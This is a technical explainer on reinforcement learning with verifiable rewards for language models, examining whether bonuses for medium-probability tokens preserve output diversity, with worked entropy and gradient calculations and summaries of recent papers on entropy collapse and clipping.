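# Bonuses for medium-probability tokens: do they keep a fine-tuned language model diverse, or reward noise?

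## What is a medium-probability bonus, and what is it meant to prevent?

A medium-probability bonus is an extra reward that a language model receives in training for producing a token to which it had given neither a very low nor a very high probability. (A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark.) Models trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers often end up with only a few ways of answering, and the bonus is meant to prevent this. Rewarding less obvious tokens might preserve other ways of answering, but it might also reinforce mistakes, since a medium-probability token can be a real alternative or an error.

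There is no single standard medium-probability bonus. Researchers have published several related bonuses, weights and filters, which differ in where the probability comes from, how training uses it, and whether they also reward tokens in wrong answers.

### How a model spreads its probability

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, a sampling step draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The model is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible action. The action is the next token, and the situation the policy acts in is the prompt plus everything written since. Once a token is chosen, adding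 it to the text involves no chance, so all the randomness in an answer comes from the policy's distributions, and answers will vary little if those distributions become near-certain.

Let p be the probability that the model gave, in context, to the token it sampled. Entropy, H, measures how spread out the whole next-token distribution is, and equals minus the sum of p log p over every token in the vocabulary. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.91, or about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.67 nats, close to the two-token maximum of 0.69.

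At most positions in a trained model's output, one token is near-certain. This is no fault, since the second half of a long word or the closing bracket of an equation leaves little to decide. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a median of 0.02 nats per token for the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own replies, against 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of errors in mathematical reasoning, classed 78.4% of tokens from the model Qwen3-8B as near-certain, using a cut-off of 0.325 nats, the entropy of a 0.9/0.1 choice. A bonus for the middle of the range therefore acts on a minority of tokens, whatever its exact form.

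### One reward for the whole answer

The fine-tuning discussed here is mostly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a complete answer, called a rollout, and a program checks it, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests. The reward comes only at the end, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

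Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this, turns those rewards into a training signal by comparing rollouts for the same prompt. It samples a group, often eight, and gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of the eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones.

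GRPO assigns the same value to every token in a rollout. The step that solved the problem gets +1.73, and so does an irrelevant remark two lines earlier. The remark is made up of noise tokens, which are sampled tokens that are irrelevant or wrong in their context, even if the final answer is correct. GRPO cannot distinguish noise tokens from useful ones, and this limitation motivates much of the work on token-level bonuses and weights.

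### Two ways for the distribution to fail

In low-entropy collapse, the policy becomes nearly certain, and its rollouts for a prompt start alike, take the same approach and make the same errors. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, describe this collapse as probability mass concentrating on a small part of the vocabulary, and find that models with lower entropy give less diverse responses.

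In high-entropy collapse, the distribution instead spreads until unsuitable tokens appear often enough to derail the text, and the reward falls. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) examines training collapses in which entropy rises.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) includes passages that the model Qwen2.5-14B wrote as continuations of Wikipedia text, sorted by entropy. One low-entropy passage (0.55) is a numbered list of tropical storms that runs on from name to name, and another (0.07) is an encyclopedia entry on an episode of *The Office* that reads like a copy of the original. Around 2.5 the passages are fluent prose, around 5 they are unconnected English words, and at 7.6 they are fragments of code and broken characters. Qwen2.5-14B is a base model, without reinforcement learning, so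 the passages illustrate the extremes of low and high entropy but don't show how training leads there. They also don't establish a threshold, because an entropy of 0.07 went with copying here but is above the median for a chat model's ordinary replies.

Both failures can occur in one project. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 of training, and classes the agent's second and third versions as cases of an "entropy-explosion trap". Any remedy for entropy collapse has to avoid causing an entropy explosion.

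### Why lost alternatives matter

Losing diversity can lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training removes those rare correct answers, accuracy on a single attempt drops by only five points, but pass@64 falls from 96% to zero. The model can more than make up the five points by becoming more reliable on other problems it already solved some of the time, so its overall score can rise at k = 1 and fall at k = 64.

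*ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for this on five mathematics benchmarks. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO lowered pass@64 from 89.8% to 87.9% on the AMC 2023 competition and from 67.7% to 65.0% on OlympiadBench. It raised pass@64 on both sets of problems from AIME, a harder competition, and the five-benchmark average stalled, moving only from 68.4% to 69.0%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average fell sharply, from 59.7% to 46.2%.

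Losing diversity also harms training itself. If all eight rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every numerator in the advantage formula is zero, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) does, to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Eight near-copies will nearly always earn the same reward. This mostly just wastes computation on easy problems, but it does more harm on hard ones. If a policy still takes the right approach one time in twenty, about a third of its groups contain at least one correct rollout, and it learns from those groups. Once it has lost that approach, all eight answers are wrong and it gets no signal from which to recover it.

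The experiments of Jin and colleagues are consistent with this. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose quickly but leveled off early, as entropy fell to a low value. A second run, with a mechanism that held entropy near its starting level, reached a higher final accuracy. However, variety is worth preserving only if it contains something useful, and Jin and colleagues warn against treating entropy as a score. Across seven benchmarks, its rank correlation with average accuracy ranged from +0.63 on a test of instruction following to −0.89 on a coding test.

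### The proposal and its three shapes

Because of its gradient, ordinary training tends to remove alternatives, even ones that lead to correct answers. A medium-probability bonus is meant to counter this. It is a function b(p) of a token's probability p that is small when p is near 0 or 1 and larger in between. Three shapes are the most natural choices.

The product p(1−p), which is the variance of a yes/no event with probability p, is symmetric around its peak of 0.25 at p = 0.5. The peak of −p log p is at p = 1/e, or about 0.37. This bonus is skewed towards lower probabilities, so a token at 0.1 gets more than twice the bonus of one at 0.9. A fixed band gives the same bonus to every token whose probability is between two chosen limits and nothing to the rest. The band in the table, from 0.2 to 0.8, is only an example.

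| p | p(1−p) | −p log p | Band from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.230 | 0 |
| 0.37 | 0.233 | 0.368 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.347 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |

A token at 0.98 needs no encouragement, because the model will produce it anyway, and rewarding it takes probability away from the alternatives. A token at 0.001 is one of thousands of unlikely continuations, many of them typos, wrong symbols or changes of subject, so rewarding it may reward noise. Park and colleagues add that an update to so rare a token leaves its probability tiny, so it does little for the variety of later rollouts. Tokens in between may be the real choices, such as whether to attack a geometry problem with coordinates (0.6) or similar triangles (0.4). *HTPO* (2026) makes a similar point about entropy, describing tokens at high-entropy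 positions as forks that settle which line of reasoning the answer will follow. But a probability of 0.4 measures how often the model would write a token there, not whether the token is good. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), as its title indicates, defends rare tokens. Whether any of the three shapes actually spreads probability out is also less obvious than the curves suggest.

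The older remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a term αH to the training objective to reward the policy for spreading out its probability. It closely resembles the second shape, since H is the sum of −p log p over the entire vocabulary, while the medium-probability version uses only the sampled token's term. However, the entropy bonus doesn't distinguish which tokens supply the entropy. For example, the 0.6/0.4 choice has an entropy of 0.67 nats, and so does a distribution that puts 0.91 on one token and spreads the remaining 0.09 evenly over sixty others, so an entropy bonus rewards them equally. Under p(1−p), either token in the 0.6/0.4 choice gets a bonus of 0.24, while in the other distribution the dominant token gets 0.08 and each of the other sixty gets about 0.0015.

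Entropy bonuses are also hard to tune. Jin and colleagues note that a large α makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one does nothing, so the mechanism in their second run adjusts α during training and switches it off whenever entropy is above a target. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* shows the problem more directly by plotting where words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps" occur. Under plain GRPO, these words became confined to positions where the model was nearly certain of them, while adding an entropy term spread them widely, often to positions where entropy was excessively high.

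### Bonus, weight or filter

Once b(p) exists, there are three things to do with it, and papers that sound alike often do different ones.

An added bonus is a term added to the existing signal A, as in A + βb(p), where β sets the bonus's size. A weight multiplies the signal, giving A × b(p). A filter is a weight that can only be 1 or 0, so it either keeps a token in the update or removes it. For example, suppose a token has p = 0.5 and appears in a wrong rollout whose advantage is −0.58. With b(p) = p(1−p) and β = 1, the bonus softens the penalty to −0.33, the weight shrinks it to −0.14, and a filter that keeps the token leaves it at −0.58. If all eight rollouts failed, A is 0, and it stays 0 under the weight or the filter, but the bonus still adds 0.25. An added bonus is attractive because it provides a signal even in this case, but the main worry is that it rewards a token in a wrong answer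 when the group has no right answer to compare it with.

The bonus's effect also depends on whether p is detached, meaning that training treats it as a constant when computing gradients. If p is detached, the bonus rewards the model only for having sampled the token. Otherwise, training can also raise the bonus directly by moving p towards the peak of the curve.

*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published relative of an added bonus. The paper deals mainly with creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Its reward for each token is log p + 3 × (1−p)² × log(p/q), where p is the token's probability under a copy of the model fine-tuned on good writing, and q is its probability under the same model before fine-tuning. Both models stay frozen during training with this reward, and each answer's reward is the average over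 its tokens. The reward depends on both p and how much fine-tuning raised the token's probability. For tokens that fine-tuning made four times likelier, it is about 0.08 at p = 0.02, 0.58 at p = 0.4 and −0.02 at p = 0.98, so it is higher in the middle than at either end, as proposed. For tokens that fine-tuning left unchanged, the correction is zero and only log p remains, which favours the most probable token.

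GRPO scales each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the rollout was sampled. Park and colleagues replace this with the ratio of the two values of p(1−p), rather than multiplying the update by p(1−p) itself. Both ratios equal 1 for every token at the moment of sampling and differ only once the policy changes. When a token's probability has risen from 0.9 to 0.95, GRPO's ratio is 1.06 and theirs is 0.53, so their method weakens the update to an already dominant token. For a token that has gone from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratios are closer, at 2.0 for GRPO and 1.8 for theirs.

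Some filters use token probability and others use entropy. *UloRL* (2025) leaves out tokens in correct answers whose probability exceeds a high threshold, but doesn't filter out low-probability tokens. *HTPO* discards the tokens at the lowest-entropy positions. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies choosing tokens by entropy and scaling them by probability as separate techniques. Entropy describes a position and probability describes the token drawn there, so a high-entropy position can yield a very unlikely token.

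Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine the two measures in a probability band that shifts with the entropy. They compute 1 + (log p)/H for each token and keep the token only if the result is between a negative lower limit and a positive upper one. With limits of −1 and 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the band for the 0.6/0.4 choice is 0.26 to 0.71, which includes both tokens, while the band for the 0.98/0.02 choice is 0.82 to 0.95, which excludes both. In a much flatter distribution, with an entropy of 3 nats, the same limits keep tokens with probabilities between 0.0025 and 0.22, nearly all of which the fixed band in the table would exclude.

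## Why does ordinary training remove alternatives?

When one token gains probability, other tokens lose the same amount. Training removes alternatives when it takes most of that probability from the less likely tokens. A short calculation shows when this happens.

### One update to one distribution

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the policy draws token s, which has probability p_s, and the rollout earns advantage A. Training takes a small step of size η that increases A × log p_s. This changes the logit of s by ηA(1 − p_s) and the logit of every other token i by −ηA p_i.

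*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* works out what this does to the probabilities. To first order, which means ignoring terms in η²:

Drawn token: Δp_s = ηA p_s (1 + C − 2p_s)

Any other token: Δp_i = ηA p_i (C − p_s − p_i)

C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. It equals the chance that two independent draws at this position would give the same token, so it is high when the policy is nearly certain (0.96 if two tokens have probabilities 0.98 and 0.02) and low when the distribution is flat.

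The second formula implies that a token the policy didn't draw also becomes more likely if A is positive and p_s + p_i is smaller than C. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.9 at some position and a hundred others have 0.001 each, C is 0.81. Reinforcing one of the hundred takes probability from the dominant token, but the reinforced token receives only about 2% of it. The other ninety-nine share the rest, whatever they happen to be.

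### Peaks and valleys

Adding up the probability changes gives the change in entropy:

ΔH = −ηA × B, where B = p_s log p_s − Σ p_i² log p_i + H(p_s − C).

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* derives the same result in a different form. It gives each token the score S = p(H + log p), and B is the drawn token's score minus the average score under the policy. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise splits the change in entropy into the advantage and a factor that doesn't depend on it. The advantage sets the direction and size of the push, while B, which depends only on the distribution and the token drawn, determines whether an upward push narrows or widens the distribution.

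Comparing a drawn token's probability with C is a convenient way to approximate the sign of B. *A Gradient Perspective* calls the token a peak if its probability is at least C and a valley if it is below C. Peaks and valleys can each have a positive or negative advantage, which gives four cases.

| Token drawn | Reinforced (A > 0) | Penalised (A < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak (p_s ≥ C) | Entropy usually falls | Entropy usually rises |
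| Valley (p_s < C) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Reinforcing a peak usually strengthens a token that already dominates, and penalising a valley also raises the leading token's probability, so both rewards and penalties can narrow the distribution. Penalising a peak shifts probability to the alternatives, and reinforcing a valley lowers the leading token's probability. In the paper's measurements on SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, the models sampled valleys much less often than peaks, and mostly at positions with much higher entropy.

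A token's probability alone doesn't determine which case applies. The table below compares two distributions in which the reinforced token has p = 0.40. In the first, the other two tokens have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.05. In the second, there are ten other tokens, each with a probability of 0.06.

| | Rivals at 0.55 and 0.05 | Ten rivals at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.465 | 0.196 |
| H before the update | 0.845 | 2.055 |
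| p_s log p_s − Σ p_i² log p_i | −0.0316 | −0.1186 |
| H(p_s − C) | −0.0549 | +0.4191 |
| B | −0.0865 | +0.3005 |
| Entropy change if ηA = 0.1 | +0.009 | −0.030 |

In the first distribution the 0.40 token is the runner-up. The update moves it to about 0.427 and the leader to 0.523, which brings the two closer together. In the second, the same token is already the leader. It rises to 0.416 and each rival drops from 0.060 to 0.058. (A step of 0.1 is only for illustration. *On the Entropy Dynamics* puts η at around one millionth in practice, which is why the first-order formula is accurate.)

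This ambiguity affects only tokens with probability below 0.5. A token above 0.5 must be the likeliest one, and *A Gradient Perspective* proves that reinforcing the likeliest token never raises entropy to first order. The paper also proves the rule for valleys, but the rule is only a tendency for peaks other than the likeliest token. In the distribution (0.14, 0.46, 0.40), C is 0.391, so the 0.40 token is a peak, yet B is −0.008 and reinforcing the token still raises entropy slightly. *On the Entropy Dynamics* uses a different threshold, e^(−H), which is exact only when a single logit changes, whereas a real update changes all of them. In this example e^(−H) is 0.37, so it also gives the wrong sign, and only B is reliable.

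All of these formulas assume that the logits at each position can change independently of those at other positions. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. In a real network, all positions share the same parameters, so an update at one position also changes the distributions at others.

### Why the pushes don't cancel

A rare token gets a bigger push when it is drawn, so entropy collapse can't be fully explained by likely tokens being drawn and reinforced more often. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and both always earn the same positive advantage. Reinforcing the common token lowers entropy by 0.0009 per unit of ηA, while reinforcing the rare one raises it by 0.09, 99 times as much. The policy draws the common token 99 times as often, so the two effects cancel exactly. *On the Entropy Dynamics* proves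 more generally that when the policy learns from its own fresh samples, the average of B over the tokens it might draw is zero.

So for entropy to fall steadily, the advantage has to be related to the token's probability. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance. Averaged over the tokens the policy might draw, the entropy change is approximately

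ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log p, p × A).

Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have higher advantages, because the covariance is then positive, and rises when rare tokens do. For example, if a policy chooses one approach with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and their average advantages are +0.25 and −1 respectively, the expected update lowers entropy by 0.089η. If the signs were reversed, so that the rare approach worked better, the update would raise entropy by the same amount.

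On this account, much of the entropy loss is learning, because the model is usually right when it is confident and training makes it more confident. Cui and colleagues found smaller covariances on hard prompts, where the model's most probable tokens are less likely to lead to success. This is encouraging for preserving alternatives, which matter most on hard prompts.

The formula doesn't protect an equally good alternative, though. If two approaches succeed equally often, training doesn't systematically push against the rarer one, but chance can still remove it. A group of eight rollouts has a 43% chance of containing no example of a token with probability 0.1, and when such a group succeeds, training reinforces only the common approach. If this happens often enough, the rare approach becomes too rare for training to recover.

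In real training, the covariance account explains the overall trend in entropy better than it predicts the effect of any particular update. Cui and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as a single action and updating only on fresh samples. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve over training closely resembled the curve of entropy loss. Jin and colleagues then recorded the covariance between token log-probabilities and advantages under five training settings, and found only weak rank correlations with the entropy change. They suggest that this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales each parameter's step using a running record of its gradients. The two findings are compatible, because two curves can both decline over a long run without matching from step to step.

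Cui and colleagues also found that a small fraction of tokens have much higher covariance than the rest. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method excludes a random selection of high-covariance tokens from the update, about two in every ten thousand tokens. Their KL-Cov method instead penalises changes in the probabilities of the highest-covariance tokens, relative to the policy that sampled them. With Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.8% under GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. With the 7B model, the gains were only about two points.

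Later comparisons were less favourable to Clip-Cov. Jin and colleagues ran a control that dropped the same proportion of tokens but picked them at random from those with positive advantages. Average accuracy was almost the same (44.9% against 45.0%). Clip-Cov kept more entropy (0.21 against 0.06) and had a higher pass@64 on the mathematics benchmarks (75.8% against 73.1%), so choosing tokens by covariance seems to help variety more than accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the accuracy of a 7B run with Clip-Cov fell on MATH500 from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as its answers grew to the length limit and almost none reached a final boxed result. Nearly every rollout was failing by then, so most updates had no reward signal and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

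### Does reward have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues are best known for a curve. Across 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, they found that accuracy R and entropy H followed

R = −a × exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. The curve also implies that most of the gain comes early. A run that starts at an entropy of 0.5 will have made 84% of its possible gain by the time entropy is down to 0.1. In their runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement on average. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of training predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%.

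Cui and colleagues' curve describes training without entropy control. They note that other training set-ups show different patterns, and they saw no relationship between entropy and performance once they intervened to control entropy. They don't claim that the curve is a general law, which would mean that any method that preserved entropy had to give up reward. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a curve of the same form, but only when the policy that training aims at earns full reward and the learning rate follows a particular exponentially decaying schedule.

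Jin and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy. Their plain GRPO run ended with an entropy of 0.018 and an average accuracy of 45.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. The run that held entropy near its starting level ended with an entropy of 0.309 and an accuracy of 45.4%, and its pass@64 was 73.8%, compared with 71.3% for plain GRPO. Very low entropy doesn't always ruin accuracy either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH500. The curve therefore describes unmodified training well, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost by adding a bonus or filter.

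### Which tokens drive the loss?

To separate the effects of rewards and penalties, Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more in one run, and only on tokens with advantages of zero or less in another. The model's entropy was 0.366 before training. Rewards alone lowered it to 0.015, slightly below the plain GRPO run, while penalties alone raised it to 0.884. This fits the four cases if most drawn tokens are peaks, as *A Gradient Perspective* found. Both runs ended with an average accuracy of 42% to 43%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO, and the run with penalties alone also lost eight points of pass@64 on coding and instruction following.

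*UloRL* narrows the cause further by excluding "well-mastered" tokens from training, meaning tokens in correct answers with a probability of at least 0.99. In all three Qwen3 models tested, which wrote answers of up to 128,000 tokens, entropy gradually fell under ordinary training but rose when these tokens were excluded.

The cancellation described above explains this result, even though a single token at 0.99 hardly changes entropy. Many small decreases from 0.99 tokens offset the occasional large increase from a 0.01 token, so masking the 0.99 tokens lets the increases accumulate. The result shows that near-certain tokens contribute enough to change whether entropy rises or falls overall, but it doesn't show that they are the original source of the collapse. It also means that the extra entropy may come from rare tokens of any quality. *UloRL* treats a continuous rise in entropy as harmful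 to stability, and its final method masks the well-mastered tokens only while entropy is below a target. This kept entropy close to the target in all three models.

The training data also matter. When Jin and colleagues trained on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000, final entropy fell from 0.118 to 0.024. Pass@64 on the mathematics benchmarks dropped from 74.4% to 69.6%, a loss that average accuracy didn't reveal because it rose from 44.1% to 45.1%.

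### How clipping treats rare tokens

The calculation so far assumes that the model learns from each batch of rollouts once. But training often reuses a batch for several updates, and by the second update the model has changed since it generated the answers. GRPO limits this drift by clipping, which ignores a rewarded token once its probability has risen above an upper limit, typically 1.2 times its original value, and a penalized token once its probability has fallen below 0.8 times that value.

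These limits affect rare tokens far more than common ones. A token sampled at a probability of 0.01 stops receiving reinforcement once it reaches 0.012. A token sampled at 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) examines how clipping changes the share of the gradient that each kind of token supplies. Before clipping, the push on a drawn token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so a token with probability 0.2 gets four times the push of one with probability 0.8. The probability ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the rollouts also varies more for rare tokens. In theory its variance grows as (1 − p)², and the measured exponent was 1.90. In gradient measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, low-probability tokens dominated while the two policies were still close. As the policies moved further apart,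 clipping removed more and more of those tokens, until high-probability tokens dominated.

This reversal may explain the reported gains from two contradictory recipes. One trains only on high-entropy positions, where low-probability tokens are common, and the other restrains those tokens. The first used 16 updates per batch, by the end of which clipping had removed many of the most erratic low-probability tokens. The second used only two updates, so those tokens were still contributing large, noisy gradients. The effect of a weight or bonus based on p could likewise depend heavily on how often training reuses its rollouts.

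Clipping can lower or raise entropy, depending on which limit applies. The upper limit blocks updates that reinforce rare tokens, most of which would raise entropy. *DLER* (2025) reports that the tokens affected are often transitional words that start a new step of reasoning. Entropy stays higher when the lower limit applies, because it blocks updates that penalise rare tokens and would otherwise lower entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion in theory and experiment.

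Jin and colleagues varied the two limits separately, with four updates per batch. Accuracy and pass@64 are averages over the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Upper limit | Lower limit | Final entropy | Accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
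| None | None | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Entropy always changed in the predicted direction, and the upper clipping limit had by far the larger effect. Raising it increased pass@64 by 2.5 points and reduced accuracy by one point. But clipping can't be the main cause of entropy loss, because entropy still fell to less than a fifth of its starting value when clipping was removed. Entropy also fell to 0.118 in a run with one update per batch, where clipping never acts.

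Loosening the upper limit is not a safe fix either. *UloRL* tried the same value of 1.28 with answers assembled from segments that successive versions of the model had written, and entropy exploded. Tightening the lower limit is also risky. When *A Gradient Perspective* did this for SmolLM3-3B on questions about tables and text, clipping blocked updates from more of the penalised rare tokens, entropy rose and training collapsed.

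## Does rewarding medium-probability tokens spread probability out?

Rewarding medium-probability tokens often doesn't spread probability out. A detached bonus, which gradients don't flow through, does so reliably only if less likely tokens at a position get a larger bonus than likelier ones. A bonus that peaks at medium probabilities doesn't guarantee this. With three or more tokens to choose from, p(1−p) gives the most likely token the largest bonus. Letting gradients flow through the bonus can reverse this effect.

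### The expected push on a token

Suppose training pays a detached bonus b(p) for each token the policy samples, and set aside the reward for the answer. The bonus then acts like an advantage, so each draw changes the logits as in the previous section, with b(p_s) in place of A. Averaging over all the tokens the policy might draw gives

Expected push on the logit of token i = η p_i (b(p_i) − b̄),

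where b̄ = Σ p_j b(p_j) is the average bonus at that position. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derive the same expression for a policy that makes a single choice and receives a fixed reward. The only difference here is that the reward changes whenever the probabilities do.

A token's logit rises only if its bonus exceeds the average. Adding 10 to every token's bonus would change nothing in expectation, because the average would also rise by 10. The gradient includes the factor p_i because the policy can reinforce a token only when it samples it. Mei and colleagues give an example in which the best of three options gives a reward of 5 and the others give 4. The gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the best option does, however large the possible improvement.

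Raising a token's logit doesn't always raise its probability, because under softmax each token's probability depends on all the logits. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change across all tokens.

The formula also provides a test for entropy. Combined with the covariance formula from the previous section, it gives an expected entropy change of

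−η Σ p_i² (b(p_i) − b̄)(log p_i + H).

Both brackets average to zero when weighted by p. Weighting by p² gives likely tokens more influence, so if b rises with p, both averages become zero or positive. The brackets also rise together, so the sum can't be negative. A detached bonus that rises with probability across the tokens at a position therefore never raises expected entropy there. Likewise, one that falls with probability never lowers it. A bonus for medium-probability tokens rises and then falls, so its effect depends on which part of the curve the tokens occupy.

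### Why p(1−p) favours the leading token

If there are only two tokens, with probabilities p and 1−p, both receive the same bonus, p(1−p). The expected push on their probabilities is therefore zero, whether the split is 0.5/0.5 or 0.98/0.02. With a third token, the bonuses can differ, so the expected push is no longer always zero.

| Token probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus p(1−p) | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
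| Bonus minus the average of 0.216 | +0.024 | −0.006 | −0.126 |
| Expected push on the logit, for η = 1 | +0.014 | −0.002 | −0.013 |

To first order, a step with η = 1 takes the leader from 0.600 to 0.605 and lowers entropy from 0.898 to 0.893 nats.

This isn't a quirk of the example. The difference between the bonuses of any two tokens is

p_i(1 − p_i) − p_j(1 − p_j) = (p_i − p_j)(1 − p_i − p_j).

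The last factor is the chance of drawing neither token, so it can't be negative. The likelier token therefore gets at least as large a bonus as the other, and a strictly larger one if a third token exists. Even when the most likely token has probability 0.85, far past the curve's peak, it gets a larger bonus than any other token, because the others share the remaining 0.15. The most likely token's bonus is above average unless all the tokens are equally likely.

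By the entropy test, a detached p(1−p) bonus never raises expected entropy. Its downward pressure on entropy fades as the distribution narrows to two tokens, so the bonus alone doesn't drive the policy to certainty. It might help limit high-entropy collapse. But it works against the alternatives it was meant to protect, as does any other single-peaked bonus that is symmetric about 0.5.

### When −p log p restores an alternative

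For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the −p log p bonuses are 0.095 and 0.230, and their probability-weighted average is 0.108. The resulting push on the logits is −0.012 for the more likely token and +0.012 for the less likely one. With only two tokens, the less likely one always gets the larger bonus, so the bonus moves their probabilities closer together.

If the remaining 0.1 consists of a hundred tokens at 0.001, the result reverses. Each of these tokens gets a bonus of only 0.007, against an average of 0.086. The leader's push is now +0.008, so the bonus sharpens a distribution that already gave the leader 90% of the probability. When the leader has 0.9 and the other tokens share the rest equally, they gain probability if there are three or fewer of them and lose it if there are four or more.

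When three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bonus pushes the second token up and the other two down (by −0.005, +0.014 and −0.009, in order). If no token's probability exceeds 0.37, where the bonus peaks, more probable tokens get larger bonuses and expected entropy falls. For example, among ten reasonable continuations with probabilities near 0.1, −p log p favours whichever is slightly more probable. The bonus therefore suits a choice between two or three tokens better than a choice among many.

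### The entropy bonus pays for surprise

The quantity −log p is called a token's surprisal, because it is large when the token was unlikely. Its average over the distribution is H. Differentiating H with respect to the logit of token i gives

p_i(−log p_i − H),

which is the expected-push formula with b(p) = −log p. At a single position, adding an entropy bonus and paying a detached bonus equal to surprisal are thus the same thing in expectation.

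*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives the logit gradient of reverse KL divergence, which measures how far a policy is from a reference distribution. Minimising this divergence produces exactly this push if the reference gives every token the same probability.

Surprisal falls as probability rises over the whole range, so rewarding it always favours spreading probability out, whatever the unlikely tokens are. Suppose the top token has probability 0.9 and a hundred others have 0.001 each. The push on the top token is −0.61, and the push on each rare token is +0.006. To first order, the hundred rare tokens together gain 0.056 of probability per unit of η, whereas a single runner-up at 0.1 would gain only 0.036. An entropy bonus therefore gives more probability to a scattered tail than to one real alternative with the same total probability, while rewarding −p log p takes probability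 from that tail.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) use a bonus of this kind in *CDE*. The bonus is the average surprisal of the tokens in an answer, capped at a fraction of the answer's reward. They warn that without such a cap, the model might learn to produce surprising but low-quality text.

They also contrast their bonus with an entropy bonus, arguing that entropy at a position is the same whichever token the policy draws, so an entropy bonus can't penalise a confident error. This is correct if training adds entropy as a detached reward, because every token then gets the same bonus and the expected update from it is zero. It doesn't hold for the usual entropy bonus, because training differentiates the entropy with respect to the model's parameters.

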